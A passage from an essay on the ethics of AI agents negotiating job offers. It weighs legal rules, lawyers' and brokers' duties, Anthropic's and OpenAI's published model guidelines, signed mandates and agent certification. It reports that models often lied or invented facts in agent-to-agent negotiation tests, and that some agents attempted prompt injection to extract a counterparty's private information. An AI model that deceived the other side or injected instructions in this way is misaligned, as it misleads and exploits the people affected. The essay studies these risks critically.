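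The appeal to custom is the weakest part of this view. It works between two professionals who both know that "final" often means "final for now", but an applicant who last changed jobs eight years ago may take the word literally. In the control group of the levels.fyi trial, more than half of the tech workers with offers never tried to negotiate.

### Owing honesty and restraint

Wertheimer's puzzle is much easier to resolve when the agent lies. If the applicant accepts $62,000 because the agent told her that the employer could pay no more, her consent depends on a falsehood, and she might have asked for $70,000 if she had known the truth.

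Wertheimer suggested judging the price in a deal that involves no lying against the price a competitive market would produce. By that test, a $56,000 salary is unfair even though the applicant gains from it, because other firms pay at least $66,000. The employer could pay her $66,000 and still gain $14,000 a year.

There are also reasons to hold an AI agent to a higher standard than a human recruiter. A recruiter who misleads an anxious applicant may feel ashamed or worry about meeting her at work. An AI agent has no such restraints unless someone builds them in, and its instructions may be used in thousands of negotiations. Requiring honesty from agents on both sides would protect employers too, since an applicant's agent can easily invent a rival offer.

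Restraint is harder to define. Nearly every gain in bargaining comes from some weakness on the other side, such as impatience or a lack of alternatives, so an agent that refused to benefit from any weakness could hardly bargain. A workable duty would have to specify which weaknesses the agent must not use, perhaps a misunderstanding of the offer or a private hardship that the applicant never chose to reveal. People who agree completely about lying could still disagree about which weaknesses to include.

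An agent that is considerate toward the other side can also leave its own principal worse off. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books their principals would have ranked lower so that every participant got one. That was reasonable in a book exchange among coworkers, but a worker would have good reason to complain if her agent gave up $3,000 of her salary to be considerate to her employer.

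### Making the two sides more equal

Even if the employer's agent never lies and ignores everything it has inferred about the applicant's private life, it may still run on the better model, and the employer can still wait without much harm. Honesty rules would not stop the agent from holding out for another round, as GPT-5.2 did in the supply-chain experiments.

With an equally good agent of her own, the applicant might get an even split of the $25,000 surplus. Her wage would then be $67,500, which is $11,500 more than the low offer. If her agent also found her a firm offer of $66,000 elsewhere, an even split would give her $73,000. But equal agents don't guarantee a market wage. If the employer could hire an equally good candidate for $70,000, it would pay her no more than that, and if she would still accept as little as $55,000, an even split would give her only $62,500.

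The Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports the view of Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran the large negotiation contest at MIT. She says that strong models could give negotiating expertise to people who could never afford a representative, but that inequality would grow if the best agents went mainly to those with the most resources.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest equalizing agents more formally, through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A hospital could share out shifts this way by giving each nurse 100 tokens a month. One nurse might spend 60 to keep a Saturday free, while another might spend 60 to avoid night shifts. But the auction would only settle which nurse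 gets which shift, and the hospital would still set the hourly rate.

Rules for individual agents may also miss harm that many agents cause together. For example, if most firms in a trade used an agent that opened at $56,000, and many applicants accepted, market pay would fall below $66,000. A rule that tied fair offers to market pay would then permit lower and lower offers, even if every agent followed it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that asking whether a single model behaves well is too narrow once agents routinely deal with one another, and that it matters more whether a person harmed by the combined outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

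Giving both sides equally capable agents also has drawbacks. In Project Deal, the price hardly changed when both sides had the better model, so buyer and seller might each pay for an upgrade and still agree on about the same price. Equally capable agents can also lie to each other equally well. So even someone who cares mainly about equality has a reason to want rules of conduct.

### What lawyers and brokers already owe

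The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most U.S. states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A lawyer must also disclose a material fact if silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. Otherwise, lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side what it doesn't know.

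The official comment on the rule allows puffery, the exaggeration that negotiators expect from one another. Estimates of value and claims about what settlement a client would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact. The association's ethics committee said in 2006 that a party may, for example, insist that it won't settle for less than $200 when it would take $150. The committee also said that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20.

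A negotiating agent under the same rule could falsely say that the employer won't go above $62,000, but it could not invent a rise in insurance costs to support that claim. Many of the lies in the earlier tests between AI models were invented facts of this kind, so even the fairly permissive standard for lawyers would rule out much of what current models do.

A lawyer who breaks the profession's rule can lose the license to practice. An AI agent has no such license, so any penalty would have to fall on the employer that used the agent or the company that developed it.

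A stockbroker's duty is different because it protects the client. Brokers in the United States must use reasonable diligence to get a customer the best price available under current market conditions. Regulators can check this because markets publish prices continuously, so an examiner can compare a trade with what other buyers were paying at the same moment. Salaries have no such record, so an examiner could tell that $56,000 was below the market range, but not whether this applicant could have got $68,000 or $71,000 from this employer.

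A best-price duty would be most useful for agents that represent workers. An agent paid like Dex has a reason to settle early, but doing so would breach a duty to seek the best available salary. The duty would not help the person on the other side, though, and it would require an employer's agent to push wages down.

### What AI developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote to shape how its models behave, says Claude should be useful to those it works for without being unsafe, unethical or deceptive. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent that party's interests. It should basically never lie, and it should not use technically true statements to create a false impression. This is stricter than the rule for lawyers. A Claude agent may keep the employer's limit secret, but it should not claim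 that the limit is $62,000 when it is $80,000.

The constitution's chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who follows a client's wishes but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison helps less with pay, because no code specifies how low an opening offer may be. The chapter also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it does on request, and it generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that depends on another person's free choice. So an agent that invented a one-hour deadline would be more at fault than one that passed on the employer's. A delegate that sent a false claim would be more at fault than an adviser that drafted it for a recruiter to send, though the applicant would be equally misled.

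It is also unclear whether an applicant is one of Claude's principals, which Anthropic lists as the company itself, the operators who build products with its models, and the end users. She might count as a user if she types into an employer's chat window, even though the agent is bargaining against her. This could matter a lot, because the constitution doesn't let operators turn Claude against its users by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Someone who is not a principal has only the more general protection of honesty and consideration.

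OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms.

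These values can conflict in a salary negotiation. Faithfulness to the employer favors a low wage, while attention to the applicant's circumstances favors a higher one. Negotiators' professional norms tolerate bluffing about a limit, but honesty counts against it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly objects that values often conflict throughout the document, and adds that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in a hard case.

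The Spec also ranks its principles. Mowshowitz explains that only OpenAI can set the highest-level principles, and that users can explicitly override the user-level ones. For a job applicant, this ranking may matter more than the wording, because a principle does little to protect her if the employer can switch it off.

Neither document shows how a model behaves in practice. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, released before Anthropic published the constitution, often lied in the model-to-model tests described earlier.

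### Signed mandates, check-ins and certificates

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how its agents should negotiate for people, including over pay. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas under discussion, not company policy.

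One proposal is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. In the salary case, the document might authorize offers of up to $80,000, list the data the agent may use, and require a manager's approval before the agent withdraws an offer. If the agent exceeded its authority, the employer and the developer could at least establish which of them was responsible.

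A mandate alone would mainly protect the people who sign it, not the applicant, who may never see it. The employer can't show it to her during the talks without revealing its limit. It could instead send her a hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. In a later dispute, an arbitrator could recalculate the code from the mandate and confirm that the employer hadn't rewritten it. Nothing in the reports indicates that Anthropic has considered this.

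Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal during a negotiation. Frequent checks take far more of an employer's total time than a worker's. If each negotiation has five rounds and each check takes five minutes, a worker spends 25 minutes on her one negotiation, while a firm that hires 200 people spends about 83 hours, so employers will want fewer checks. Workers should probably insist on approving any acceptance or refusal, since a job their agent turns down may not be offered again. Frequent checks also don't guarantee honesty, because even a manager who approves every message may approve a lie.

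Agents must also decide how far to trust one another. 凤凰网 reports that some agents in Vaccaro's experiments attempted prompt injection, slipping instructions into their messages to trick the other agent into revealing private information. An agent that is too trusting might give up its principal's reservation wage this way, while one that is too suspicious might dismiss an honest final offer as a bluff and lose the job. According to Colliander, Anthropic wants its agents to be skeptical without becoming "paranoid".

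According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap pointed to the broker's duty to seek the best price and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. The report suggested that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

The second test would be easy to run. A worker could rank ten possible job packages, and the agent could separately rank them based on what she had told it. If the two rankings matched only as loosely as Anthropic found with books, she would know to brief the agent further before letting it accept anything. Certification also addresses a problem that customer choice can't easily solve, since people in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent.

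A worker could learn from a certificate of this kind that her own agent is competent and understands her, but not how the employer's agent will treat her. For that, the exam would also have to test how an agent treats the other party, for example by checking whether it lies about its limit when a lie would win a better price.

### Five moves against one applicant

The table applies each view to five things the employer's agent might do in the example. The legal column covers U.S. law for an applicant without a union.

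| Move | Only what the law demands | Honesty and restraint | What would weaken the move if the sides were more equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening at $56,000 | Allowed | Honest, but unfair if it targets her ignorance or need | A published pay range |
| Falsely calling $62,000 final | Usually allowed | Forbidden | A good offer from another firm |
| Using her inferred debts | Depends on the state and the source of the data | Forbidden | Savings, or a union that bargains for her |
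| Setting a one-hour deadline | Allowed | Forbidden without a real reason | An adviser that can assess the offer at once |
| Leaving a misreading of benefits uncorrected | Sometimes forbidden | Forbidden | An agent that checks the benefits plan |

Opening at $56,000 is honest because it involves no false statement, and the applicant can answer with $75,000. The agent would be dishonest if it told her, when asked, that $56,000 was a normal salary for the job. Restraint is a stricter standard, and the offer is harder to defend under it because the agent chose the figure only after inferring that she would take $55,000. Even if opening offers are meant to be low, this one is $10,000 below anything other firms pay, and it would succeed mainly if she doesn't know that or can't wait.

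If an agent that can pay $80,000 calls $62,000 its final offer, the lawyers' rule treats this as ordinary puffery, but Anthropic's treats it as a lie. If the agent also falsely says that the payroll system blocks anything higher, even the lawyers' rule may forbid the claim, because it is a statement of fact. An employer bargaining with a union would run a further risk by refusing to change its offer, as General Electric found with Boulwarism.

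An employer could easily get around a duty not to bluff by telling its agent that $62,000 is the limit while a manager stands ready to approve $80,000 if the applicant walks away. The agent would then sincerely call the offer final. An honesty rule therefore has to cover what the principal tells its own agent, and a dated, signed record of the agent's instructions would be useful evidence.

Honesty doesn't prohibit the agent from using the applicant's debts, because it can do so without saying anything false to her. The objection is that she didn't volunteer this information and that it has nothing to do with the job. A bill that Colorado's governor vetoed would have banned the practice. Federal law requires an employer to get a worker's written permission before obtaining a credit report on her, but software that infers her debts from her browsing may not need a report. Under the Model Spec,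 as Mowshowitz describes it, models must not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent barred from using debts should therefore not get a "financial urgency score" from another program.

Whether the one-hour deadline is fair depends on the employer's reason for it. An employer whose second-choice candidate must answer a rival firm by five o'clock has a real deadline and can explain it. If the employer set the deadline only to stop the applicant from looking up salaries, the urgency is false. US law generally lets an employer withdraw an offer at any time before the applicant accepts. It does protect time to think in a related case, when an employer asks a departing worker aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims. The employer must then normally allow at least 21 days to consider the agreement and seven more to cancel it.

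Misreading the benefits does the most direct harm. Suppose the applicant writes that she can accept $58,000 "since the health plan covers my family". The plan covers only her, and family insurance would cost her $5,000 a year. The agent had estimated that she would take $55,000, but that estimate reflected the same mistake, so her true minimum is $60,000. If the agent stays silent and she accepts $58,000, she will be $2,000 a year worse off than if she had refused the job, so the agent's silence can't be defended by saying that she gains from any deal she accepts.

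The law may already require the agent to correct her misreading of the offer letter. A lawyer usually has no duty to volunteer facts, but US contract law can treat silence as a misrepresentation when one side knows that the other has misread a written agreement. If her mistake were about market pay instead, the law would generally leave it to her to find out. An honesty rule could reasonably follow the same distinction, requiring the agent to correct mistakes about what it is offering but not to research her alternatives.

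### What an outsider could check, and what each duty costs

The next table restates the five moves as duties. The costs are what the employer might lose in this example, and they would vary by applicant.

| Duty | What an outsider would need | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't open below market pay | The offer and a good salary survey | Up to $10,000 a year |
| Don't falsely call an offer final | The messages and proof of the true limit at the time | $4,000 a year if $62,000 becomes $66,000 |
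| Don't use inferred debts | Access to the system | Up to $10,000 a year, overlapping with the first duty |
| Allow two working days to answer | The times of the messages | About $110, plus the risk of losing another candidate |
| Correct a known misreading | The messages and the benefits plan | At least $2,000 a year, or the loss of the hire |

At a salary of $66,000, the employer gains $14,000 a year from her work, or about $54 for each of 260 working days. The $110 is that gain over two days. A minimum time to answer is therefore cheap, and it is easy to check because the applicant can prove a violation with her own copy of the messages.

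The duty to correct a misreading is nearly as easy to check. An investigator would compare what the candidate wrote with the benefits plan and confirm that the agent had access to the plan. It would be harder to show that a human recruiter had noticed the mistake, but the investigator could run the agent's model on the same messages many times and see how often it detects the error.

A rule against opening below market pay would lead to disputes over the market rate, because the employer could choose a lower-paid job title for comparison or describe the applicant as inexperienced. The rule would also be the closest of the five to a minimum wage, so there is a good case for leaving it to legislatures and unions.

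The ban on using an applicant's debts is the hardest to check from outside. An auditor with access to the system could submit the same application a few hundred times with the debt data and a few hundred without it, then compare the average offers. Even this test could miss a system that infers money trouble from her address or how quickly she replies.

### Whether employers would choose the harsher agent

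If one developer's agent refuses to bluff and another's will do anything legal, employers may buy the second one. A firm could also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify, and train it to bluff. Any developer that imposed duties toward counterparties on its agent would then lose customers without helping applicants.

This worry is weaker for honesty than for restraint. In Project Swap, ruthless instructions improved an agent's result by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of what a better model added. An employer that replaced a strong model with a weaker but more ruthless one would probably get a worse deal. In the tests between models, lying was associated with a small gain, which would be worth about $475 in this example. Many employers would give that up to avoid a lawsuit or a new employee discovering the lie in her first month. These results come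 from agents bargaining with each other, though, and an inexperienced person might be much easier to fool.

An honest agent also has a commercial advantage. Applicants who know that agents bluff will ignore the word "final", even when it is true. If a certificate showed that an agent never lies about its limit, applicants would have reason to believe the limit it stated. A real limit of $62,000 would then work as the kind of commitment Schelling described, and could let the employer pay a lower wage than bluffing would. Honest agents may therefore remain competitive partly because their honesty can be bad for workers.

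Restraint has no such advantage. An employer that ignores what it can infer about this applicant's debts might pay her $66,000 instead of $56,000. If 20 of the 200 people it hires in a year were in her position, it would pay an extra $200,000. A competitor that used such inferences would keep that money, and a developer is unlikely to stick to its published values for long under that pressure. A law that binds every employer would remove the competitor's advantage, if someone could inspect the systems. A union contract could do the same within one firm, but most applicants have no union to negotiate it.
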